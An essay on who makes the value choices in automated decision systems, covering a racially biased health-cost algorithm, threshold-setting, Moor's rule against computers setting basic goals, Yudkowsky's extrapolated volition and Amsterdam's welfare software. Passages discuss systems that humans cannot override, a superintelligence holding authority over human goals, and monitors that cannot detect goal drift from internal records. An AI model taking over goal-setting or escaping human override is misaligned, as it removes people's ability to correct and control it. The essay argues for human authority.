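# Who decides what counts as good AI use: human value choices in automated decision systems

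## The value choices inside an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as a benefits office's eligibility conditions. Others compute a score using a formula or a model trained on past records. Companies and public bodies use these systems to decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims to investigate and which patients get extra care. The provider, which builds or supplies a system, is often a different organisation from the deployer, which uses it to make decisions.

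Building or using an automated decision system involves value choices, which the facts alone do not settle because they depend on what people think matters. For example, a bank's records can show how often borrowers with a given history repay, but the bank still has to decide how many good borrowers to turn away to avoid one default. Somebody has to decide, roughly in this order, whether to automate the decision at all, what the software should predict, how high a score should trigger action, which measure of fairness to meet, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, which uses are off limits, and who may challenge the results and change the system later. Organisations often make several of these choices without noticing, by accepting a default or using whatever data they already have.

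### Whether to automate

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that the choice of whether to use an automated system at all should come before any question about how it treats different groups. This choice is easy to skip because arguments about software tend to start from its errors. One of the chapter's examples is facial analysis, where narrowing the gap in error rates between racial groups does not address people's fear that the authorities will use the technology to oppress them.

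The effects of automation depend on how decisions were made before. An agency may translate its written rules into code. People still set the rules, but code has to be exact and policies often aren't, so programmers fill the gaps and make policy that nobody authorised them to make. Code also leaves little room for unexpected cases. The chapter describes a system for assessing whether ill people qualified for a state-funded caregiver, in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

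An organisation may instead train a model to imitate its staff's past judgments, such as the grades teachers gave to essays. The model then repeats whatever was wrong with those judgments, but looks more objective than the teachers did. If the organisation has no rule to copy, it may use data to derive one by finding which facts about people best predict some outcome. Any debate among officials is then about which outcome to predict, rather than how much each criterion should count.

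### The target

That outcome is the system's target, the measurable quantity it predicts or ranks by as a proxy for what the deployer cares about. In a well-documented case from American health care, the target was a poor proxy.

In the 2010s many US health systems ran programmes for patients with complex needs, with dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals relied on commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers could rarely examine them, because the companies kept the data and methods private. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, however, obtained a widely used algorithm's inputs and scores at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later medical records. They published the results in October 2019 as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

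The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients were also sicker at the same score by measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

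The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, was built to predict each patient's total medical cost over the coming year, and this choice of target caused the problem. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost 35,541 dollars and White patients 34,059. But Black patients generated 1,801 dollars less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the obstacles that poverty puts between patients and doctors, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system.

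To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients in both groups were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no working system knows in advance, so it is a better measure of the gap than of what a repair would achieve. The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

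| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target and tolerably on the others, so a technical comparison gives no strong reason to prefer one. But the proportion of Black people in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

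Doctors, who had the final say over most enrolments, corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had drawn names at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which by their measure cut the bias by 84 per cent.

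Obermeyer and colleagues call the original target a reasonable choice on its face, since the programme existed partly to save money and the whole industry predicted cost. Barocas and colleagues raise the less charitable possibility that saving money was the real goal, with no concern for whose health improved. In that case the target fitted the goal, and the complaint is about the goal. The scores can't settle which account is right, because they would be the same under both.

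### The threshold

Someone has to choose a system's threshold, the score above which it acts, for example by flagging a person for investigation. The system can flag someone it shouldn't (a false positive) or miss someone it should flag (a false negative). For a given model, moving the threshold to reduce one type of error generally increases the other.

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) describes this kind of choice in science generally. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but would settle for less certainty that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

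For a system that flags people, the argument becomes a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that a person really is a case the deployer is looking for. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Leaving the person alone is wrong with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper course when

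$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$$

and rearranging gives the rule: flag when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Suppose a welfare office has five claimants whose probabilities of having been overpaid are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If officials think a missed overpayment is four times as bad as a needless investigation, then $c_{FP}=1$ and $c_{FN}=4$, the threshold is 0.2, and the office investigates four people. If they think a needless investigation is four times as bad, the values are swapped, the threshold is 0.8, and the office investigates one. With the same data and the same model, whether the other three people are investigated depends on which error the officials consider worse.

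*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of the rule, which also covers correct decisions that carry costs of their own. Each error then counts only for what it costs beyond the correct decision. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, and only their ratio affects the result. It can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank blocks a large card payment that is probably genuine. Elkan notes that standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which suits a deployer who thinks both errors are equally bad. Any deployer who keeps that threshold makes the same judgment, knowingly or not.

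In practice, the cost figures mix facts with values. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, models the use of wearable sensors to screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. If a patient whom the screening misses has a 2.5 per cent chance of a stroke within the year, the threshold is 0.381. It drops to 0.293 at 3.7 per cent and to 0.218 at 5.5 per cent. Stroke risk is a medical fact, but counting the harm in money and leaving out lost quality of life, as this model does, is a value choice. A different unit could change all three thresholds. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are reliable, meaning that about one in five of the people who score 0.2 have the condition. The probabilities became less reliable in this sense when Bench added noise to the sensor signals.

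Police in Durham, England, faced the same choice with HART, a tool that forecasts whether a person in custody will reoffend. According to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, a validation study found the tool right about 63 per cent of the time overall. Its builders, in consultation with the police, had made it 98 per cent accurate at avoiding the error the force feared most, which was forecasting low risk for someone who turned out to be high-risk. The opposite error affects people the tool rates as more dangerous than they are.

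### Handing over probabilities

A technical team might reply that it can supply the probabilities and leave the value choices to the deployer. Jeffrey made this case against Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). A scientist who declares a batch of polio vaccine safe may not know whether a doctor will give it to a child or a vet will give it to a pet monkey. The doctor needs to be surer than the vet, so one verdict cannot suit both, and applying the doctor's standard everywhere would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. In his view, the scientist should give both the probability and let each decide.

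Elkan's recommendation to train a model on the data as they come and apply the costs afterwards holds up well as engineering advice. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) examined the common alternative of building the decision-maker's error costs into training. This backfired in both applications they studied, and applying the costs after training worked better. Developers can also show what different values would imply. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on routing donated kidneys, sets up its evaluation for seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, with the threshold falling from 0.91 to 0.1 as the ratio rises.

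Rudner had expected the objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the point was among the most serious difficulties for his own view. The philosopher Katie Steele later supported Rudner on different grounds. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, she argues that advisers have to report their findings in a form that policy makers can use, and that putting them into that form takes value judgments.

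In the health case, the provider made the important value choice before any hospital saw a score, by choosing cost as the outcome to predict. The software forecast cost accurately, but the gap in health between Black and White patients appeared at every cut-off above the median score, so no hospital could have removed it by adjusting the threshold. Jeffrey's division of labour lets the deployer set the threshold, which is a real gain if the deployer thinks about where to set it, but the provider still chooses what the system predicts.

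### Fairness, weights, limits and challenges

A fairness measure is a formula that compares how a system treats groups, such as the share of each group that it wrongly flags. Reasonable measures can conflict, so a deployer may have to choose among them, as Amsterdam did with its welfare algorithm. Whether a system counts as fair also depends on the target outcome. The hospital's software was fair if fairness means that people with the same score go on to have the same costs, but not if it means that they are equally ill.

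The threshold rule above treats every false positive as equally harmful. A needless investigation may do far more harm to a family with no savings than to a comfortable one, and a deployer can choose to take that difference into account. When there isn't enough for everyone, some weighing of people is unavoidable, since a place given to one patient can't go to another. Barocas and colleagues cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing assistance, in which authorities ranked veterans above households struggling with heavy rents. The authorities rarely explained this ranking, even though helping those households seemed closer to the policy's basic purpose. To use a predictive system, officials would at least have to state their goal. But they would then have to combine need, merit and other criteria into a single number, usually a weighted sum, and the weights seldom get much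 public debate.

When an organisation prohibits a use, no gain elsewhere can make that use acceptable, as it could if the organisation had only given the use a large negative weight. The philosopher James Moor proposed one such prohibition, that computers should never set our basic goals and values.

Another choice is contestation, or how affected people can challenge a decision or the standard behind it. A loan applicant can tell a loan officer about a mistake in the credit file, but an online form may have no place to report it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people should be able to challenge the standard as well as individual decisions. They distinguish uncertainty about a norm, which a system might reduce by learning more about its surroundings, from cases in which no agreed norm exists yet. In those cases, people have to deliberate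 because more mathematics cannot supply the norm. They therefore ask developers to build channels through which affected people can help shape the criteria, and to treat dissent as evidence that the design may need to change.

### Good choices and legitimate ones

We can ask whether any of these choices was a good one, whether the right party made it, and whether anyone can undo it. Often the answer is yes to one question and no to another. An elected council may debate a threshold openly, vote on it, and still pick one that sends investigators to hundreds of blameless households. A contractor's programmer may resolve a vague rule humanely without having the authority to resolve it. Legitimacy here concerns the second question, whether the party that made a choice had the right to make it.

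If the programme is there to help the sickest patients, the repaired health algorithm has a better target, and the 84 per cent figure is good evidence for that. The figure has no bearing on whether a manufacturer and a few academics were the right people to choose a target for hospitals across the country. Changing the target was simple because the data and the training process could stay the same, but finding the fault was much harder and required access that outsiders seldom get. The repair also could not restore the care that a patient passed over in 2014 missed that year.

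If every system reflects values, objecting that a particular one is not neutral achieves little. People need a way to tell legitimate from illegitimate influences of non-epistemic values, meaning values other than those, like accuracy, that serve the search for truth. Philosophers call this the value demarcation problem. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* surveys the proposed solutions, and applying them to the hospital's original algorithm shows how much they differ.

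Axiological strategies involve approving or rejecting particular values. The cost target seems unfair, but people can reject it on that basis only once they agree on what the system should be fair about, and in a plural society they often won't. Consequentialist strategies are based on results, which in machine learning usually means measured performance, and the algorithm performed well on its own measure. Coordinative strategies are based on whether a choice meets others' expectations, for instance by following accepted standards. The algorithm also meets this test, because predicting cost was the industry standard.

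Functionalist strategies distinguish values by the role they play. In the philosopher Heather Douglas's version, values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not serve directly as reasons to accept a claim. This rule suits thresholds well. It permits Rudner's judgment about how serious errors would be and forbids flagging a claimant because officials want the claimant to be guilty. It helps less with targets, where the question is what to gather evidence about. Systemic strategies evaluate the whole social arrangement around a system, and a market in which outsiders could hardly ever inspect the product would probably fail by that standard.

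*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes a test for choosing among the strategies, called contextual adequacy. A good strategy should lead to systems that are fit for their purpose, given their users, methods and background conditions. High performance is not enough, and some purposes should be rejected outright. By this test, the cost algorithm was adequate for finding expensive patients but not for finding the sickest ones, which seems right. But the result depends entirely on the purpose, and the test does not settle who chooses the purpose when the hospital, the insurer, the manufacturer and the patients want different things.

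## James Moor's rule: computers should never set our basic goals and values

People who disagree about who should choose a system's purpose can still agree that a computer shouldn't. The philosopher James Moor defended a version of this view in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), arguing that computers should never choose our basic goals and values. He would let them diagnose patients, drive cars and perhaps one day run much of society, if tests showed they did it well. Most of his paper is about whether computers are competent to make decisions, but the rule at the end depends on a claim about who has the authority to make them.

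### Deciding, and having the power to decide

Moor began with the objection that computers can't make decisions. In the narrow sense, making a decision means arriving at one, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror. In the broad sense, it also includes examining and weighing the options. According to the objection, a computer decides only in the way a tossed coin does.

Moor's counterexample was A. L. Samuel's checkers program. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula that weighted different features of the board. By playing many games, some against itself, it adjusted the weights until it beat a human champion. Samuel could not have programmed in the right moves, because by his estimate a computer would need 10<sup>21</sup> centuries to explore every path through a game. Moor also denied that deciding has to be conscious, since drivers in heavy traffic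 make complex decisions while thinking about something else.

Another objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers as tools. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Having the power requires being in the right situation and having the authority. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. People can give a computer power in the same way, and Moor warned that they hand over control when they do.

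### Competence as something to test

Moor thought only evidence could show how well a computer decides. Logic sets some limits. For example, no computer can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But people can't do that either, so what matters is how computers and people compare at a given task. In 1979 he thought nobody knew how they compared at most tasks. He criticised Herbert Simon and Allen Newell for predicting in 1958 that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, and Hubert Dreyfus for concluding that significant further progress was extremely unlikely.

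Evidence that a computer makes good decisions comes from its record and from the justifications it gives, and the importance of each depends on the task. In betting on horses, the standard is clear because a horse either wins or doesn't, so a bettor's record matters much more than the reasons for the bets. Justifications matter more when standards are fuzzy and correct decisions are hard to count. In grading, for example, a colleague can still check a professor's reasons. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, applied more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached a recommendation. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

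This approach also gave Moor reasons to distrust computers. In one of his examples, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, but the computer has only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. He argued that "the computer says so" should not count as a reason to accept a decision until someone has tested the computer's competence at making it.

### Weizenbaum's objection

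Joseph Weizenbaum, who created a famous chatbot in the 1960s, thought that computers should not do certain tasks, however well they performed them. The SSRC's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes his distinction between deciding, a form of calculation that people can program, and choosing, which takes judgment and draws on things like emotion. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his claim that "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans". His examples included the work of judges and psychiatrists. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but said it would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

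Moor answered that Weizenbaum had mistaken a lack of information for a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat the members of a tribe better than any of them could, and a computer that never gets an infection may be very good at treating infections. He also argued that Weizenbaum had not shown that a computer's reasons must always be unacceptable. A computer might support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Perhaps none ever will, but Moor did not think that was inevitable.

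This deals with the claim that a computer's reasons must be bad, but it doesn't fully deal with the claim that the judge should be a person even when a computer's reasons are good. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, presents the view that a computer that can't feel pain or understand what it is to be human is not a moral agent, so its decisions differ in nature from a person's even if they are no worse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) similarly suggests that exercising authority may require a capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack.

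Moor agreed that computers are not morally or legally responsible for their decisions. He concluded that the people who delegate a decision stay responsible for it, and must keep asking how good the computer is and why it is better to use one. Whether that is enough for a convicted defendant depends on what the state owes them. If it owes them a judge who can personally answer for the sentence, Weizenbaum has a case however well the computer performs.

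### Three maxims and a rule

Moor then considered three limits that sound sensible and gave a counterexample to each.

- Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. A computer that chose which shoe people put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer's medical decisions saved many lives, that would be a powerful moral reason to let it decide, even if people would rather do so themselves.
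- Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space voyages, is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it may be worth some loss of competence.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans can't override. Suppose that computers drive far more safely than people, and that accidents soar whenever people take the wheel back. It could then be better to make overriding impossible in practice.

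Some later evidence supports the worry behind the driving example. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the example covers only single decisions on the road. If people could never withdraw computers' power to drive, they would have lost control of the whole arrangement and could not exercise the continuing responsibility that Moor gives them.

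The counterexamples are all based on consequences. Moor generally thought that people should use computers wherever doing so best serves their goals and values. But he held that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or how to prioritize them. His examples of basic goals include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and seeking truth.

Moor gave two reasons for this rule. First, basic goals are the final norms for judging actions, so by definition there are no further goals for judging a change to them. Second, we want computers to work for our goals, so we don't want them to replace those goals, for instance by promoting computer welfare at the expense of human welfare.

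The lack of a higher standard for judging basic goals can't support the rule on its own, because people also lack one when they change their basic goals. A society that came to value liberty above happiness would have no higher goal against which to check the change. If that were a reason to forbid computers from changing basic goals, it would also be a reason to forbid people from doing so. The premise that computers should work for our ends singles them out, and it concerns whose goals count, regardless of a computer's abilities. In Moor's terms, a computer might acquire the ability to choose goals and still not have the power to do so.

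Moor's tests of competence would be little help in judging a computer's choice of basic goals. A record of correct choices needs a standard of correctness, and a justification has to start from something the audience already accepts. We could check a new goal against the goals we kept, but we still wouldn't know how to rank them.

### Johnson's objection

Moor's rule covers priorities among goals as well as the goals themselves. He thought it would restrict computers very little because people rarely change their basic goals, but questions of priority come up constantly. A welfare office, for example, weighs claimants' peace of mind against public money when it decides how many needless investigations to accept for each overpayment it catches.

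Deborah Johnson, of the University of Virginia, argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that nobody can follow the rule, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, the hospital software that predicted cost ranked patients' health against the hospital's budget, though nobody designed it to. Engineers who choose a fairness measure build a similar ranking into their system. A trained model can also make a trade-off that no person has considered. If that counts as choosing values, forbidding computers to choose values would rule out most of their useful work.

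The best reply is to separate acting on values from having the authority to set them. Li and colleagues distinguish clarifying a goal from revising it. A machine can clarify an existing intention, because that means supplying information. Only the principal, their term for the person or institution entitled to set the system's goal, has the authority to establish or revise that goal. For example, a hospital that wants to help its sickest patients could use software to discover that cost is a poor way to identify them. Changing the aim to saving money would be a revision, which the hospital would have to make.

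On this reading, Moor's rule requires that people with the right authority can find the value choices in software and change them. It doesn't require software to be free of values, which is impossible. Finding these choices can be hard. Hospitals used the cost target for years without seeing what it did to Black patients, and nobody can approve or reject a trade-off they haven't noticed. It can also be unclear whether a choice clarifies a goal or revises it. The aim of a programme for "patients with complex needs" is vague enough that its managers might have thought the cost target merely clarified it. The reply therefore preserves the rule by giving people a duty to look for value choices, and to keep looking as the system changes.

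### Letting a machine work out what we would want

Moor wanted to protect the goals people have, but those goals may rest on mistakes. Some people have proposed that a machine should work out what we would value if we were better informed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his volition, box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to apply this idea to humanity as a whole by predicting what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had characters closer to the ones they would like to have, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where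 those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky sketched three quantities for judging predictions of people's extrapolated wishes. Spread is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how far they contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so agreement would not be a simple majority vote. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would stop or ask a programmer. Yudkowsky was already revising these ideas as he wrote, and came to doubt that rules about degrees of agreement belonged in the starting design.

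He went to such trouble mainly because he thought programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and any short list of principles they wrote would leave out much of what people care about. He also thought present-day values may include something as bad as slavery that seems normal to us, and a machine that could predict our regret could help us avoid it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. People give a machine a procedure for finding a standard, rather than the standard itself. One such procedure is extrapolating humanity's volition, and another is telling the machine to do whatever is morally right.

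Yudkowsky saw it as an advantage of his plan that humanity would never hand its future to an outside power. The machine would answer a question about us, which looks like Li and colleagues' clarification, but the question itself contains value choices. Someone has to decide what counts as being better informed and whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would start with the people alive today and let their extrapolated wishes settle whether chimpanzees should count. He rejected starting from each individual's wishes separately, because that would permanently fix the rules for how individuals affect one another. He also accepted that different starting points might lead to different final answers.

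In his essay, the programmers make that decision. To restrain them, he suggested that they ask what advice they would give their worst enemies if those enemies were building the machine, and then follow that advice themselves. He imagined terrorists advising an atheist programmer, who would never accept an instruction to follow the Qur'an. Their best advice would be to distrust present opinions and include everyone. This is a serious attempt to find terms that no faction could reject, but the programmers only imagine the other factions' agreement.

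Yudkowsky also considered a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. He worried that any good future would contain things that horrify us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. That worry is reasonable, but it makes a veto hard to interpret, because the judge might struggle to tell whether they were recoiling from moral progress or from a real mistake.

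*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recommends that AI's accounts of what a public collectively wants be used to help people understand themselves better, and warns that making them binding would be "profoundly disempowering". An extrapolated volition could also serve as advice that living people may reject. Yudkowsky follows a similar rule among humans, giving the last word to a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he thought a superintelligence would need different precautions.

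### Would knowing better give a machine the right to decide?

Suppose a machine did know better than we do what is right. In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund sets out the traditional argument for putting those who know best in charge. It holds that political claims can be true or false, that a few people know the truth much better than others, and that their knowledge is a strong reason for them to hold power. He objects that nobody's superior knowledge is evident enough for all reasonable citizens to accept it. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

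Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. The crazy and the vicious don't qualify, but many people who are simply mistaken do. Even if the pope knows God's will, that alone doesn't entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. By the same reasoning, people who reasonably doubt a machine's moral insight would not have to obey it, even if the machine was right.

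Estlund thinks democracy still needs some tendency to reach good decisions, but it needn't be the most accurate method available. Tossing a coin gives no one more say than anyone else, but nobody would accept laws made that way. A jury's verdict binds people partly because trials tend to get the facts right, and it still binds them, within limits, when the jury gets them wrong.

Jason Brennan replies that people can lose power for being incompetent, even if expertise can't give anyone a right to it. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that citizens have a right to competent government, and that universal suffrage violates it. He admits that restricting the vote to competent citizens seems to fail Estlund's acceptability test, but considers it less unjust than letting everyone vote. Applied to machines, his argument would justify stopping incompetent people from setting our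 goals, but it would justify putting a machine in their place only if no group of people was competent enough.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies several theories of authority to a superintelligence with limited governing powers. Joseph Raz's theory could allow it legitimate authority in a narrow range of cases. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. They needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its performance for themselves. A machine that set drug doses might meet this test, since doctors can see whether patients recover, but one that set basic goals would leave no comparable record to judge. Philip Pettit's stricter theory defines domination as an unchecked capacity to interfere in people's lives, whether or not anyone uses it. Even a perfectly benevolent machine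 would therefore dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

Whether a machine could know better than we do depends on what morality is. Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. If they are right, our basic goals could be mistaken and a machine might discover it. A high score on a test of moral questions would be evidence that the machine knew better only if the test's answers were correct. Realism therefore weakens Moor's claim that we have no standard for judging a change in basic goals. It does not affect his premise about whose ends computers should serve, and Estlund designed his argument to work even if there are moral truths that only a few people know.

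Constructivists such as John Rawls think that principles of justice are the ones people would agree to under suitable conditions. A machine might be very good at predicting that agreement, but the principles would get their force from the agreement, not the machine, and someone would still have to specify the conditions. If morality depends instead on each person's attitudes, a machine might identify a person's values more accurately than that person can, which would make it an excellent adviser to them.

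Noncognitivists think that moral judgments express attitudes and are neither true nor false. If they are right, there are no moral truths for a machine to know, although it could still correct our factual errors and point out our inconsistencies. Estlund advises against relying on this view to defend human authority, because it is permanently controversial and, even if it is correct, someone still has to show why people, or a democracy, should decide.

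### Hard choices

Another argument for people to keep making some decisions themselves is that these decisions have no right answer for a machine to find. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, bases this argument on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone choosing between a career as an accountant, which offers more security, and one as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure, may find that neither seems better overall. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But adding 500 dollars a year to the accountant's salary needn't make accounting better. So neither career is better than the other, and they aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par".

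Kozlovski argues that when options are on a par, people choose by committing themselves to one, and so decide what kind of person to be. A programmer could easily write software that picks a career, but anyone who let it pick would give up the chance to make that commitment.

Sceptics can object to the salary test that one career may be better and we are too ignorant to tell, in which case a better-informed machine might help. The commentator Stephen Downes objects to Chang on different grounds, arguing that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, as people do, and learn our actual values from our examples. That may be true, but a system that learns what accountants and musicians chose can at most predict what someone like them would choose. If the options really are on a par, the prediction gives nobody a reason to choose the same way.

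Kozlovski extends the argument to societies, asking whether they should give priority to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. This extension needs more support, because a health agency that commits to the worst off imposes that commitment on patients who may disagree, while someone who chooses music over accounting bears most of the consequences themselves. The argument explains why no expert, human or machine, could settle the question by calculation, but not why the agency's commitment should bind those patients.

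### A 2026 defence of human authority

*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that human judgment is a structural requirement of any AI system that serves human purposes. An anchor is a point where outside information or human-authorised standards enter the system. Part of the argument is mathematical. If two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the record cannot judge both correctly. Li and colleagues compare this to checking a reference in a paper, since an invented reference can look the same as a real one until someone searches the literature.

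They also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least $p$, given that the earlier steps were correct, then a run of $L$ steps is entirely correct with probability at least $p^L$. To keep that figure at or above a target $\tau$, the longest run between checks is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, checks can be 13 steps apart. Raising $p$ to 0.99 stretches the gap to 68 steps. A more reliable machine therefore needs fewer checks, and other machines can do many of them.

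This mathematics doesn't require a human, since a sensor or a database could supply the missing information. The human requirement comes from the assumption that the system serves human purposes and pursues a goal set by an authorised person or institution. Human authority over the goal follows almost directly from that assumption, just as it does from Moor's premise that computers should work for our ends. Someone who thinks a wiser machine should set our goals would reject the assumption, so the mathematics wouldn't persuade them.

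Li and colleagues add practical detail that Moor's paper lacks. For tasks such as setting policy goals or research agendas, they would have AI provide analysis and advice while the principal decides. Where rules require a person to approve a decision, that person needs enough evidence and time, and the power to stop the system. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. Moor's rule doesn't address that question either. The manufacturer that chose cost as a measure of patients' needs didn't break the rule, because people made the choice.

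## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: choosing what fair means

Amsterdam city officials made the value choices in the city's welfare software themselves, as Moor's rule requires. They set the aim, chose a measure of fairness, gave reasons for it and tested the software against it. An advisory council representing welfare claimants still asked them to stop, partly because it saw no democratic control over their work.

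Smart Check screened welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigating. The city started designing it in 2019, used it on live applications in 2023 and cancelled it that November. The public record is unusually good. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, the city handed over the code as soon as journalists asked for it. Privacy law barred the city from releasing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals.

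### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. They may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home, and payments may stall in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

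Officials hoped software would be better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. They wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since claimants have to repay money they weren't entitled to. In one document, the city projected that the software would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year.

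The city had reasons to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk.

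### Building and testing the model

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations so that it would learn which details of an application were associated with a finding that the case was worth investigating. The city used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what produced a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies for them, such as postcodes.

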